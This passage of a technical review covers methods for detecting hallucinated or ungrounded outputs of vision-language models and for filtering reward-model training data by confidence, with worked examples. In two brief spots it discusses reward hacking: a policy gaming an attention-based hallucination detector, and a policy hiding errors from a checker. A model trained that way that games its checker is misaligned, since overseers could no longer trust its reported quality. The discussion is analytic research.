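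The researchers kept the log-probability so that the method wouldn't favour implausible responses. As with the ratio, how well this works depends on α. With α set to 7, as they did for LLaVA-1.5, raising attention from 5% to 30% changes the score by 12.5 points, while raising the probability from 0.001 to 0.8 changes it by only 6.7. If attention varied that much between two words, it would outweigh the likelihood. Cho and colleagues explain that the models need different values because their vocabularies and numbers of visual tokens differ. Using a single setting of 0.25 for all three models lowered the average result by only 0.2 points.

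Across the four benchmarks, choosing the response with the highest LookBack score beat random choice by an average of 3.5 points for LLaVA-1.5, 3.0 for Qwen2.5-VL and 3.3 for InternVL3. These gains are 1.3 to 2.1 points larger than those from Self-Certainty. LookBack adds little computation because the model calculates its attention weights anyway, and only one number per word has to be kept.

Cho and colleagues' random-image test gives better evidence that LookBack's score depends on the image. With an unrelated image, LookBack lost 90% of its advantage over random choice on LLaVA-1.5's captions. On VQAv2 questions, it did slightly worse than random choice (59.5% against 60.4%). Self-Certainty lost far less of its advantage.

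People also tended to judge LookBack's captions more accurate. The researchers sampled 50 images for which LookBack and Self-Certainty chose different captions, and collected 300 judgments comparing the two. People chose LookBack's caption in 50% of the judgments and Self-Certainty's in 35%, and rated the rest as ties. The two methods had shown no overall difference on the automatic score, which only counts objects.

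For one-word answers, LookBack can't improve on likelihood because it ranks them by probability alone. The attention in $A_t$ comes from the step before the model chooses the word, so it is the same for "yellow" and "green". The attention term can only distinguish answers whose earlier words differ. This limitation follows from the formula and matters for judges that return a single word or grade.

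LookBack also works poorly on comparisons. When asked whether some stuffed animals were bigger than a baby, LLaVA-1.5 attended strongly to the image at both nouns and at the comparison itself. LookBack selected that response, but the comparison was wrong. HallusionBench has many such questions, and using LookBack to choose among 25 InternVL3 responses gave 56.9% on it, slightly below the 57.2% from random choice.

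### Why more attention does not mean less hallucination

LookBack combines attention with likelihood, which makes it hard to tell how much attention contributes on its own. Park and colleagues tested an older score, SVAR, that uses only the amount of attention to the image. Across four models and four datasets, its AUROC ranged from 29% to 62% and averaged 48%, which is no better than guessing.

Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues (2026), in *HaloProbe*, explain why attention looked more useful in earlier research. They analysed the objects that LLaVA-1.5 named in captions of 5,000 photographs. On average, the model's attention to the image was higher when it named real objects than when it named invented ones. But when they compared words at the same position in the caption, attention to the image was as high or higher for invented objects at most positions.

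Both results can be true because attention to the image falls as a caption grows, and hallucinated objects tend to appear later in the caption. The numbers below are made up to show how the reversal works.

| Objects | Attention early in caption | Attention late in caption | Share that appear early | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.30 | 0.10 | 80% | 0.26 |
| Invented | 0.32 | 0.12 | 30% | 0.18 |

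Invented objects get more attention in both parts of the caption, but their overall average is lower because most of them appear late, where attention is lower. This is an example of Simpson's paradox. Repetition also skews the comparison, because the first mention of an object gets more attention than later ones and captions repeat real objects more often. Among first mentions at the same position, the difference between real and invented objects largely disappeared.

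A detector that relies on average attention may therefore mostly detect late words. It would still find some hallucinations in ordinary captions, but it would penalise a true detail at the end of a long description and miss an invented object at the beginning. A policy trained against such a detector could get a better score by moving its invented objects earlier. LookBack's average over all layers and heads is the kind of measure Zohrabi and colleagues criticise, although nobody has checked whether word position explains LookBack's gains.

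Their own detector, HaloProbe, uses the attention of individual layers and heads and handles position and repetition separately. One classifier learns from examples in which real and invented objects are equally common at each position and number of repetitions. Its output f is the probability that an object is real under these artificial conditions. Another classifier estimates the probability g from position and repetition alone. Bayes' rule combines them:

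$$\frac{p(\text{real})}{p(\text{invented})} = \frac{f}{1-f}\cdot\frac{g}{1-g}.$$

Suppose f is 0.6. If 95% of objects at that position are real, the combined probability that this one is real is 97%. If only 60% are real, it is 69%. The separation stops the main classifier from using position as an easy shortcut. In these captions, a detector that called every object real would be right more than 84% of the time.

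### Training a detector with blacked-out images

A detector can learn to recognize image use from a model's internal state if its training includes cases where the image is missing. Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) do this in *Grounded or Guessing?* with a method called BICR. It leaves the VLM unchanged and trains a small separate network, the probe, to estimate the probability that the VLM's answer will be correct. The probe reads the VLM's hidden state, the list of numbers that represents the whole input just before the model starts to answer.

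For each training question, the VLM processes the real image and then a black image of the same size. Let $c_{\text{real}}$ and $c_{\text{black}}$ be the probe's confidence in each case. For questions that the VLM answered correctly with the real image, training adds the penalty

$$\max\big(0,\; \gamma - (c_{\text{real}} - c_{\text{black}})\big),$$

where γ is the smallest acceptable gap. With γ = 0.2, confidences of 0.8 and 0.7 give a penalty of 0.1, and confidences of 0.8 and 0.5 give none. Two other terms reward the probe for accurate and well-calibrated predictions on the real images.

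Khanmohammadi and colleagues trained a probe for each of five VLMs on 20,000 questions about everyday photographs. They tested the probes on 30,514 questions from seven datasets, including medical images and financial charts that were not in the training data. The table shows averages over the five VLMs.

| Method | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| BICR | 78.63% | 7.09% |
| Similar probe without black images | 76.57% | 9.31% |
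| Larger probe that reads every layer | 74.85% | 8.30% |
| Asking the VLM whether its answer is true | 55.66% | 38.04% |

Most of BICR's advantage over asking the VLM comes from reading the hidden state, which the simpler probe does too. The black images add a smaller but consistent improvement. BICR had the highest AUROC on all five VLMs, and removing the penalty lowered its average by 3.32 points. Its calibration was less consistent. On Qwen3-VL, for example, its calibration error was 8.91%, compared with 5.43% for the larger probe.

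The black images are needed only in training, so scoring a new question takes one ordinary pass through the VLM. But BICR then estimates correctness from patterns it learned on other images, without a comparison for the new one. The penalty also covers every correct answer, including those the VLM guessed from the text. If the VLM answers "red" for every fire engine, training still teaches the probe to assign higher confidence when a real photograph of a red one is present. Khanmohammadi and colleagues accordingly describe their method as a way of predicting correctness, not a direct measurement of grounding.

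BICR estimates confidence before the VLM writes anything, so it gives the same confidence whatever the answer turns out to be. For reward data, this means it can't rank two captions of the same picture or check a caption that another model wrote. It could estimate whether a judge's verdict will be right, since the judge's prompt already contains the picture and the answers, but that would require labelled examples of the judge's verdicts. The researchers tested BICR only on questions about still images and left video to future work.

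### Checking whether the image fits the question

All of these scores require access to the VLM's internals. A separate checker can work with any VLM, including one that returns only text. *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) presents TC-LIA, which uses CLIP to test whether an image is relevant to a question before the VLM's answer is released.

CLIP processes an image in layers and represents it as a set of patches. At each layer, TC-LIA compares every patch with the question and averages the ten closest matches. If the image is relevant, the match should grow stronger in the later layers. The final score is

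$$0.50\,c + 0.25\,l + 0.15\,g + 0.10\,m,$$

where c is the similarity between the whole image and the question, l is the average patch match in the later half of the layers, g is how much this exceeds the average in the earlier half, and m is the slope across all layers. If the score is too low, the system withholds the answer.

Miah and colleagues tested 14 VLMs on 19,004 inputs, split equally among those with the right image, a wrong image from the same domain, a wrong image from another domain, and a black image. The mirage rate, which is the share of all inputs where a model answered despite an unsuitable image, was 57.3–75.0% without a filter and 7.5% with the TC-LIA filter. The maximum possible rate is 75% because a quarter of the inputs had the right image. Without the filter, the models answered 76–100% of the unsuitable inputs, and the filter let 10% of them through.

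TC-LIA probably also rejected many relevant images, possibly as many as 36% of them. It sorted inputs into relevant, irrelevant and blank with 83.5% accuracy. Wrongly accepted inputs account for 7.5 of the 16.5 percentage points of error. The other 9 points must be relevant images that it rejected, or confusion between irrelevant and blank ones. Since the filter rarely misclassified blank images, most of these errors were probably rejections of relevant images.

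Wrong images from the same domain were again the hardest to detect. With a simple check for blank images added, the AUROC was 90.5% for wrong images from another domain and 74.0% for those from the same domain. On the chest X-rays in ReXVQA, TC-LIA did no better than chance at distinguishing the right X-ray from another patient's, with an AUROC of 49.7%. The layer-by-layer comparison may not be essential, since comparing only the final vectors from a different encoder, SigLIP, gave an overall AUROC of 90.8%, against 88.0% for TC-LIA.

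Asking the VLM itself to classify the image before answering worked well for some models and not at all for others. It cut the mirage rate of a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL from 73.6% to 9.9%, but the older BLIP-2's rate stayed at 75%. Combining the VLM's classification with TC-LIA and other signals gave rates of 5.9–7.2% for all 14 models, though this required training a classifier on labelled examples.

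TC-LIA could remove data whose picture is missing or belongs to another example. Miah and colleagues point out that it can't check the answer. In a robot video, an image of a closed drawer is just as relevant to "Pull the drawer out" as an image of an open one. TC-LIA also uses only the first frame of a video, which usually shows the scene before the robot has done anything.

### Finding each claim in the picture

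*Seeing is Believing* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes VBackChecker, a 7-billion-parameter VLM that checks an answer against the image by trying to locate what each description refers to. If it finds a match, it writes a special "found" token, and a second component outlines the matching region. Otherwise it writes a "rejected" token and explains the conflict. For example, it should reject "a person in white" if the image shows a person in black beside a white wall.

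Guo and colleagues built the training data automatically from 30,000 images. A larger VLM described the objects and altered correct descriptions to introduce errors such as wrong colours and missing objects. This produced 300,000 correct descriptions and 500,000 false ones. For the test, they collected 3,000 real descriptions from 18 VLMs, and three people checked each one against its image. About half contained a hallucination.

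| Checker | Accuracy | Hallucinated descriptions caught | Correct descriptions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| VBackChecker | 62.5% | 64.1% | 60.9% |
| GPT-4o, verdict only | 63.9% | 31.4% | 93.9% |
| GPT-4o, with an explanation | 68.3% | 53.8% | 81.6% |
| VBackChecker trained without outlining regions | 57.3% | 81.3% | 33.4% |

Learning to outline the regions raised accuracy by 5.2 points, so the link to a location helps. But VBackChecker still rejected 39% of the correct descriptions. If 200 of 1,000 captions contained a hallucination, at these rates it would discard 441 captions, 313 of them correct. The share of captions with a hallucination would fall only from 20% to 13%.

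A checker's accuracy depends heavily on the kind of description. On POPE's short questions about objects, VBackChecker was right 99.3% of the time when the absent objects were chosen at random, but only 70.3% of the time when they were objects that often appear in such scenes. A language prior also tends to supply objects that fit the scene. GPT-4o is now an old model, and a current one might do considerably better, but with accuracy varying this much, a checker's own error rate needs measuring before anyone uses it to clean data.

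### Penalising only the hallucinated words

If a checker can identify which words are wrong, training can target them directly. *Improving Vision-language Models with Perception-centric Process Reward Models* (Min, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker called PERCEVAL, which reads an image, a question and a response. It compares each claim about the image with the image itself and returns the exact phrases it judges wrong. The researchers trained it on Qwen2.5-VL responses that a stronger model, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, had checked.

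They then used it in GRPO training. Ordinary GRPO gives each response an advantage Â, which is positive if its reward is above the average for the question and negative if it is below. Every word in the response shares this value. With PERCEVAL, each token t instead gets

$$\hat A'_t = \hat A - \alpha\, m_t\, |\hat A|,$$

where $m_t$ is 1 for words in a flagged phrase and 0 for the rest. With α = 0.1, a flagged word's advantage falls from 1 to 0.9 in a good response and from −1 to −1.1 in a bad one.

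The table gives the results of different penalties for a 3-billion-parameter model. V* asks about small objects in large, crowded images.

| Penalty α | V* | RealWorldQA (everyday scenes) | MathVision | ChartQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary GRPO) | 80.1% | 62.2% | 23.4% | 83.3% |
| 0.03 | 81.7% | 63.1% | 22.7% | 84.4% |
| 0.1 | 83.2% | 64.9% | 26.3% | 85.0% |
| 0.3 | 78.5% | 61.8% | 22.0% | 84.6% |

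The best penalty improved all four scores, including those for maths and charts, where the researchers hadn't used PERCEVAL during training. The strongest penalty lowered three of the four scores compared with using no penalty. Min and colleagues suggest that flagged phrases also contain harmless words, such as articles and prepositions, which a strong penalty also penalises. The gains are modest. V* has 191 questions, so an improvement from 80.1% to 83.2% means only six more correct answers. The researchers also compared the penalties on the same benchmarks they report, which favours the setting they chose.

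With α at 0.1, PERCEVAL reduces the reward for hallucinating but doesn't reverse it. If a response reaches the right answer despite an invented detail, the flagged words still have a positive advantage, so training still makes them more probable, though it reinforces them less than the other words in the response.

Min and colleagues also looked for reward hacking. The share of responses that PERCEVAL flagged fell early in training and then levelled off. They take the plateau as a good sign, because a policy learning to deceive the checker would have driven the share down further. But the same curve could appear if the policy replaced errors PERCEVAL catches with errors it misses. To rule this out, people or an independent checker would have to examine the unflagged responses.

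PERCEVAL can also correct answers without any training. When it flags a phrase, the system cuts the response just before that phrase and lets the model continue from there. With up to 16 attempts, this raised the 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy on V* to 89.5%, compared with 85.9% for taking the most common of 16 answers. Someone who makes reward data could use the same procedure to repair a caption instead of discarding it.

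### What access each method requires

Methods that read a model's internal state take little compute, but they work only on models whose weights are available.

| Method | What it needs from the VLM being checked | Extra computation for each output |
|---|---|---|
| VAUQ | Attention weights and full token distributions | One more pass, with part of the image blocked |
| LookBack | Attention weights and token probabilities | Almost none if recorded as the model writes |
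| HaloProbe | Attention of individual layers and heads, and token confidence | Small trained classifiers |
| BICR | Hidden state at the end of the prompt | A small trained network |
| TC-LIA | Nothing | One pass through CLIP |
| VBackChecker | Its text | A 7-billion-parameter model for each description |
| PERCEVAL | Its text | A 3- or 7-billion-parameter model that writes out its checks |

Some commercial interfaces return token probabilities but no attention weights. An engineer with such a judge could ask for a one-word verdict twice, once with the real video and once with a blank or different one, and compare the probabilities of "True". Park and colleagues' result for blank images suggests that this keeps much of the benefit of masking, although they tested it on questions about still images. If the interface returns only text, the remaining options are to use a separate checker or count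 how often the verdict changes.

### When the image matters and the answer is still wrong

A model that misreads a blurred 3 as an 8 has still used the image. Blocking the digit would make the model less certain, so VAUQ would count that dependence in the answer's favour. Park and colleagues show an example in which the model attended to the right part of the picture and still answered incorrectly. The false success in the drawer video could be similar. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 described the scenery correctly, so its output depended on the video, but it also reported a pull that never happened.

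The choice of replacement image determines what such a test can reveal. Black frames show whether the judge responds to having a video at all. A video of another task shows whether it recognises the right objects. To find out whether it can tell an open drawer from a closed one, an engineer needs two videos of the same robot in the same room, one with each ending. The relevant measure is the verdict's margin,

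$$M(v) = \log p(\text{True}\mid v,q) - \log p(\text{False}\mid v,q),$$

which should be much higher for the success than for the failure.

Even this test can fail because of text the judge has already written. Suppose, as an invented example, that the judge writes notes ending with "the drawer is now open" before giving its verdict, and that the margin is 4.0 with the original video. If the engineer swaps in the video of the closed drawer but keeps the notes, the margin might fall only to 3.8. If the engineer keeps the original video but changes the notes to "the drawer is still closed", it might fall to −3.5. Changing the notes would then move the margin far more than changing the video. Welch and colleagues' masking experiment makes this pattern plausible, because explicit mentions of the answer in a model's reasoning caused most of the loss in perplexity's usefulness.

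VAUQ and similar scores have the same problem in long captions, because the model processes the original words again when the image is masked. If a caption has already mentioned an open drawer, the model can predict a later "open" from the text, and the entropy at that word will hardly rise. This small rise doesn't show whether the first mention came from the image. So if a judge describes the images before scoring, as in MJ1, the engineer should have it write new notes for the swapped video before comparing the margins.

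## What happens when reward data are filtered by confidence

Once each label has a score, most filters follow the same procedure for handling the low-scoring ones.

1. A VLM or another judge labels every example, for instance by choosing the better of two captions for a video.
2. A program scores each label by its likelihood, by an image-contrast score or by its agreement with other judges.
3. The engineer chooses a threshold, ideally with the help of some labels that people have checked.
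4. The engineer drops the labels that fall short, replaces them, gives them less weight in training or sends them to a person.

Dropping is the simplest choice and the most common. How well it works depends on which labels it removes.

### A cleaner dataset that trains a worse reward

Suppose a VLM has produced 10,000 labels, 2,000 of them ungrounded. A likelihood filter keeps 60% of the grounded labels and 50% of the ungrounded ones, or 4,800 and 1,000. The ungrounded share falls only from 20% to 17.2%, and the filter has thrown away 3,200 good labels. Another filter also keeps 60% of the grounded labels but only 15% of the ungrounded ones, which leaves 300, or 5.9%. If $k_u$ and $k_g$ are the fractions kept of each kind,

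$$\frac{\text{ungrounded after}}{\text{grounded after}} = \frac{\text{ungrounded before}}{\text{grounded before}} \times \frac{k_u}{k_g}.$$

The ratio $k_u/k_g$ is 0.83 for the first filter and 0.25 for the second. If the scores of both kinds of label follow bell curves of equal width, these filters correspond to AUROCs of about 57% and 82% for detecting ungrounded labels. With an AUROC of 57%, even a threshold strict enough to keep only the highest-scoring 10% of grounded labels would leave 13.5% of the remaining data ungrounded.

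The average also doesn't show where the errors are. In a hypothetical example, a VLM labels 10,000 robot videos by choosing between the captions "the drawer is open" and "the drawer is closed". The drawer ends up open in 6,000 videos, and the VLM labels all of these correctly. It stays closed in the other 4,000, but the VLM labels half of them "open" because such videos usually end with the drawer open. The expected caption has a higher likelihood, so the first filter keeps most of the correct "open" labels and few of the correct "closed" ones. The second filter tests whether the label depends on the image, and it keeps 60% of each.

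| | All labels | First filter | Second filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer open, label correct | 6,000 | 4,300 | 3,600 |
| Drawer closed, label correct | 2,000 | 500 | 1,200 |
| Drawer closed, label ungrounded and wrong | 2,000 | 1,000 | 300 |
| Ungrounded share of all labels | 20% | 17.2% | 5.9% |
| Wrong share when the drawer is closed | 50% | 67% | 20% |

If a Bradley–Terry reward model cannot distinguish the wrong closed-drawer labels from the correct ones, the score difference it learns between the right and wrong captions is ln(correct labels/wrong labels). This difference is 0 with all the labels, −0.69 after the first filter and +1.39 after the second. The first filter reduced the overall share of wrong labels, but a reward model trained on the filtered data scores "open" above "closed" when the drawer is closed.

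Random errors would have done much less harm. If 17.2% of the labels were wrong at random, the learned difference would be ln(4,800/1,000) = +1.57 for both open and closed drawers. Random errors partly cancel because nothing in the examples predicts them. The errors that remain after likelihood filtering all favour the expected caption, so the reward model can reduce its loss by learning the same language prior, as it does with other text-only shortcuts.

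Experiments on text confirm that reward models tolerate random errors well. In *Perplexity-aware Correction for Robust Alignment with Noisy Preferences*, Kong, Xu and colleagues (2024) randomly reversed some of the preferences between chatbot answers and trained reward models on the altered data. The reward model chose the better answer in 96.6% of test pairs when 10% of the preferences were reversed, and in 86.3% when 40% were reversed.

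### A higher bar for robot successes

A likelihood threshold can still remove many errors when the judge assigns lower probability to its wrong verdicts than to its correct ones. *VLAW* relies on this to train robots. A video model predicts what the cameras would show as the policy acts, and a fine-tuned Qwen3-VL judges each simulated attempt. The policy then learns to imitate only the attempts for which the judge's probability of "yes" exceeds the 0.8 threshold mentioned earlier. The table gives the full results on the 40 hand-labelled trajectories.

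| Rule | Successes accepted | Successes rejected | Failures accepted | Failures rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge answers "yes" | 15 | 7 | 8 | 10 |
| Probability of "yes" above 0.8 | 10 | 12 | 2 | 16 |

The share of failures among the accepted trajectories fell from 8 in 23 (35%) to 2 in 12 (17%). The threshold removed three quarters of the false successes but only a third of the true ones, so it did much better than the first filter in the example. But with just 12 accepted trajectories, the true share of failures could plausibly be between 2% and 48%.

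The filtered data seem to have helped. After two rounds of training, the robot succeeded in 86.8% of trials on five tasks, including stacking blocks and wiping a whiteboard. A policy that imitated only real successes reached 75.2%, and the original policy reached 46.0%. Each average for the two trained policies covers 250 trials, so the difference between them is unlikely to be due to chance. But the researchers did not train a policy on attempts accepted by the plain yes-or-no answer, so it isn't clear how much the threshold contributed.

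Rejecting over half of the true successes matters less here than elsewhere, because the video model can always generate more attempts. But the video model can also show success where the real robot would fail. The researchers replayed recorded actions in it, including those from 20 clips in which the real robot had failed. A version trained further only on expert demonstrations showed success in 11 of the 20, and after training on the policy's own attempts as well, it showed success in only one. A judge that reads such a false success correctly will answer "yes" with high confidence, so no threshold on the judge's probability can remove this kind of error.

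### Sending doubtful labels to people

Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues (2025), in *Preference VLM*, spend human effort on the labels that are most in doubt. Their VLM is LIV, a relative of CLIP that measures how well each frame matches a description of the task. Of two short robot clips, it prefers the one with the higher total. These preferences train a separate reward model, and the method, PrefVLM, then measures how strongly that model disagrees with each preference:

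$$D = -\log P(\text{the clip that the VLM preferred is better}),$$

where P is the reward model's probability. If P is 0.9, D is 0.11. If P is 0.5, D is 0.69, and if P is 0.02, D is 3.9. PrefVLM keeps a preference when D is below a lower threshold and reverses it when D is above an upper one. People label a random sample of those in between, as far as the budget allows. The lower threshold allows more disagreement early in training, when the reward model is still unreliable.

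The researchers tested this on five simulated tasks with doors, drawers and windows. PrefVLM used 1,000 human labels and matched or beat PEBBLE, which learns from human preferences alone and used 2,000. When people labelled randomly chosen pairs instead of doubtful ones, PrefVLM's policies did worse, but still better than PEBBLE's with the same number of labels.

Without human feedback, policies trained on the VLM's preferences almost never succeeded, and adding the filter did not significantly improve them. Ghosh and colleagues explain that the reward model learns from the VLM's faulty preferences, so using its disagreement to filter those preferences amplifies their errors. For example, if most of the labels wrongly favour clips in which the gripper only hides the drawer handle, the reward model learns this pattern. It then gives a correct label that contradicts the pattern a probability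 of 0.02, and PrefVLM reverses that label.

The VLM was also fine-tuned on the human labels, so the benefit didn't come from filtering alone. Because LIV doesn't generate text, its errors may not resemble those of a VLM with a strong language prior.

### Votes from models that have read a caption

Asking other models is cheaper than asking people. In *From Captions to Rewards (CAREVL)*, Dai, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o choose the better of two answers about an image. Another VLM captioned the image, and five text-only reward models used the caption to vote on the same two answers. GPT-4o's choice counted as a high-confidence label if at least four of the five reward models agreed with it. The researchers fine-tuned a VLM judge on the high-confidence labels.

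The researchers kept the remaining cases, replacing GPT-4o's choice with the majority's only when at least four voters disagreed with it. The fine-tuned judge then wrote ten evaluations of each case, and a separate language model scored their quality. In a final round of DPO, the highest-scoring evaluation that reached the assigned verdict was treated as preferred and all the others as rejected.

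The table shows how much each step added to the score of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL on VL-RewardBench, which tests whether a judge picks the better of two answers about an image.

| Training data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o's labels without the vote | 49.8% |
| High-confidence labels only | 54.3% |
| Low-confidence cases added, with randomly chosen wrong verdicts as the rejected ones | 54.9% |
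| Low-confidence cases added, with all but the best evaluation rejected | 67.8% |

Filtering out the low-confidence cases added 4.5 points, and using them instead of dropping them added another 13.5. Almost all of the second gain depended on how the researchers chose the rejected evaluations, so relabelling alone can't explain it.

Five votes are also weaker evidence than they appear, because every voter reads the same caption. If the caption describes a closed drawer as open, all five are likely to make the same mistake. The caption can also be too short to settle the question. The full method scored 42.6 points higher than the original Qwen2-VL on general questions and 47.2 higher on hallucination, but only 5.2 higher on questions that require reasoning. Dai and colleagues suggest that few reasoning cases passed the vote because the voters could not work through them from a caption.

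### Correcting reversed preferences with perplexity

Kong and colleagues' own method, PerpCorrect, uses perplexity to find preferences with the wrong answer marked as better. For a prompt x, an answer $y_w$ labelled as preferred and an answer $y_l$ labelled as rejected, it computes

$$\Delta = \log \mathrm{PPL}(x, y_w) - \log \mathrm{PPL}(x, y_l).$$

If the preferred answer has a perplexity of 6 and the rejected one 4, Δ is 0.41. A high Δ means the rejected answer is more predictable to the model, which suggests that the labels are swapped.

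This did not work with a model that had not yet learned from preferences, because the values of Δ for correct and reversed preferences had nearly the same distribution, centred on zero. Kong and colleagues trained the model with DPO on about 50 pairs they knew were correct, which separated the two distributions somewhat. They then repeatedly added the pairs with the most extreme values to the training data, swapping the labels of those with the highest values, and retrained the model. Finally, they fitted two bell curves to the values and swapped the labels of every pair above the point where the curves crossed.

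With 40% of the preferences reversed, a Llama 2 model trained by DPO on the uncorrected data ranked 53.2% of test pairs correctly. Training on data corrected by PerpCorrect raised this to 94.9%. PerpCorrect needs some pairs that are known to be correct. In a separate test with the same share of errors, accuracy was 81.4% with 10 of these pairs, 95.4% with 50 and 96.0% with 200.

These results are good evidence that perplexity can detect wrong labels once a model has learned what makes an answer better, but they don't show that it would detect ungrounded labels. Kong and colleagues reversed preferences at random, so most labels were still correct for every kind of question. In the drawer example, by contrast, two thirds of the closed-drawer labels are wrong after the first filter. A model that learned from the most extreme pairs might mistake the remaining correct labels for errors and reverse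 them. For reward data about images, the small set of checked pairs would at least have to include some that can only be judged by looking at the image, and the model would have to see the images.

### When the least confident examples teach more

Low confidence can mean that an example is difficult, although all of these methods treat it as a sign of error. *Confidence as a Reward* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) separated the two on text-only maths problems. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model wrote 30 solutions to each problem, and the researchers kept those that reached the known correct answer. Another model then measured confidence as the average probability of the tokens in the final answer. The researchers trained one copy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on the highest-confidence solutions and another on the lowest-confidence ones.

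The copy trained on the low-confidence solutions did significantly better on new problems. This held with each of the three models used to measure confidence. Du, Li and colleagues suggest that low-confidence solutions are more varied. A model may also learn little from a solution that is already easy to predict.

The experiment used only solutions with the right answer, so it doesn't support training on low-confidence labels in general. Without that restriction, the low-confidence group would have included many more errors. In the same research, confidence could help find correct solutions, depending on which tokens it covered. In one test, Qwen2.5 had to pick the only correct solution out of ten. Choosing the solution with the highest confidence in its final answer succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Choosing the one with the lowest perplexity over the whole solution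 succeeded only 2.1% of the time, so a filter based on that measure would have kept mostly wrong solutions.

### Reweighting instead of deleting

Qiu, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *DA-DPO*, found similar evidence in preference data about images. Their data contain 180,000 pairs of answers intended to reduce hallucination. They estimated how easy each pair was from two gaps between the preferred and the rejected answer. One is the difference in how well CLIP matches each answer to the image, and the other is the difference in their log-likelihoods under LLaVA-1.5. The method converts each gap to a value between 0 and 1 and combines them in a weighted average e, which is higher for easier pairs. The loss for a pair is

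$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big((1+e)\,m\big),$$

where m is how much more the policy in training favours the preferred answer over the rejected one than the reference model does, multiplied by DPO's usual constant.

A pair pushes m upwards with strength $(1+e)\,\sigma(-(1+e)m)$. At the start of training m is 0, so the strength is 1 for the easiest pairs and 0.5 for the hardest. By the time m reaches 3, it is 0.005 for the easiest and 0.047 for the hardest. No pair is removed, but easy pairs have more influence at first and soon have almost none.

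Qiu and colleagues compared this method with ordinary DPO on all the pairs and with DPO after deleting the easiest 10%, 25% or 50% of them. They evaluated on the hallucination benchmarks POPE and AMBER, and on GQA and SEED-Bench, which test general visual skills.

| Training of LLaVA-1.5 | POPE | AMBER | GQA | SEED-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.8 | 74.7 | 62.0 | 66.1 |
| DPO on all pairs | 84.3 | 83.9 | 45.3 | 57.8 |
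| Easiest 10% deleted | 84.9 | 85.9 | 53.4 | 50.3 |
| Easiest 25% deleted | 84.3 | 85.8 | 53.3 | 51.1 |
| Easiest 50% deleted | 85.5 | 86.0 | 56.3 | 52.2 |
| Reweighted (DA-DPO) | 85.9 | 85.6 | 59.8 | 64.8 |

On AMBER, deleting pairs worked about as well as reweighting them, but reweighting preserved far more of the model's general skill. The researchers attribute this to the variety of the data that reweighting keeps. Another possible reason is that multiplying m by a factor between 1 and 2 has the same effect as increasing the DPO constant, which holds the policy closer to the reference model. Ordinary DPO with a larger constant might therefore have preserved some of the same skills.

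This experiment deleted the easy pairs, which a confidence filter would keep. Qiu and colleagues also ran a test closer to a confidence filter, in which they divided the data into quarters by the size of the gap and trained a separate model on each. Before training, 54.7% of LLaVA-1.5's responses on a captioning test contained an invented object.

| Training data | Quarters by CLIP | Quarters by likelihood |
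|---|---|---|
| Smallest gap | 41.3% | 46.7% |
| Second quarter | 43.0% | 42.3% |
| Third quarter | 51.0% | 48.3% |
| Largest gap | 52.7% | 46.3% |

The pairs that were easiest for CLIP brought almost no improvement, so a filter that kept only those would have lost most of the benefit of the data. The likelihood gap showed no clear trend. Pairs with the smallest gaps were not always the best, which Qiu and colleagues attribute to wrong labels, such as pairs whose "rejected" answer is actually correct. A pair can have a small gap because it is difficult or because its label is wrong, and the gap alone isn't enough to tell which.

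### How hard, correct examples get lost

A filter systematically loses correct examples when its score measures something other than correctness, such as likelihood. In the earlier banana example, the correct answer, "green", had a probability of only 0.19. A threshold of 0.8 on the judge's probability would remove nearly every correct label for a green banana but keep the correct labels for most yellow ones. In robot data, the same threshold would tend to remove correctly labelled failures, and Lee and colleagues' tests showed how much a reward model needs those failures.

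One partial remedy is to apply the threshold separately to each verdict. In the drawer example, the engineer could keep the most confident 60% of "open" labels and of "closed" labels. Even if confidence were unrelated to errors within each group, 1,200 correct and 1,200 wrong labels would remain for the closed drawers. The learned score difference would be 0, the same as without a filter, instead of −0.69. This stops the filter from making the reward worse, but it doesn't remove the false "open" labels.

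Rules that require certainty about every part of an example tend to discard long examples more often than short ones. In *VRPRM*, Chen, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model that checks each step of a solution to a visual problem. A step's score is how often a model reaches the right answer when it completes the solution many times from that point. They treated a step as wrong if its score was at most 0.125 and as correct if it was at least 0.75. For reinforcement learning, they dropped the whole solution if any step fell in between. If each step has a 10% chance of being uncertain, independently of the others, 73% of three-step solutions survive this rule but only 35% of ten-step solutions.

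The filtered data still worked well in that case. With about 45,500 step labels and training examples in total, the model scored 69.2 on a step-checking test, compared with 62.2 for an earlier model trained on 400,000 examples. The models had different starting points, so the comparison doesn't isolate the filter's effect. The training method also mattered. Reinforcement learning on 40,000 filtered examples raised the score from 66.8 to 69.2, but supervised training on the same examples lowered it to 61.2.

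People did not check the labels either. A step that invents a visual detail could receive a high score if the model can reach the right answer from the question alone, and the filter would keep it as a confident, correct example.

### How to audit a filter

An engineer can test a filter for these problems by having people relabel a random sample of the accepted examples from the images, then comparing the new labels with the originals. The people relabeling shouldn't see the original labels or their scores. Sampling separately from each confidence band shows whether errors become rarer as confidence rises. The table shows an invented result for 5,800 accepted labels, with 200 checked in each band.

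| Judge's probability | Accepted labels | Wrong in the sample | Estimated wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80–0.90 | 1,800 | 36 (18%) | 324 |
| 0.90–0.99 | 2,500 | 20 (10%) | 250 |
| Above 0.99 | 1,500 | 54 (27%) | 405 |

About 17% of the accepted labels are wrong. The highest-confidence band has the highest error rate, so raising the threshold to 0.99 would increase the share of wrong labels to 27%. With 200 labels per band, the margin of error is about 4 to 6 percentage points, small enough that the difference between the two highest bands is convincing. This pattern would suggest that the judge is most confident when it relies on its language prior.

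The engineer should also break the errors down by what the image shows, since an average over open and closed drawers hid the damage in the earlier example. The engineer should also check a sample of the rejected labels to find out what the filter loses. Of the 40 VLAW trajectories, the stricter rule rejected 28, and 12 of those were real successes.

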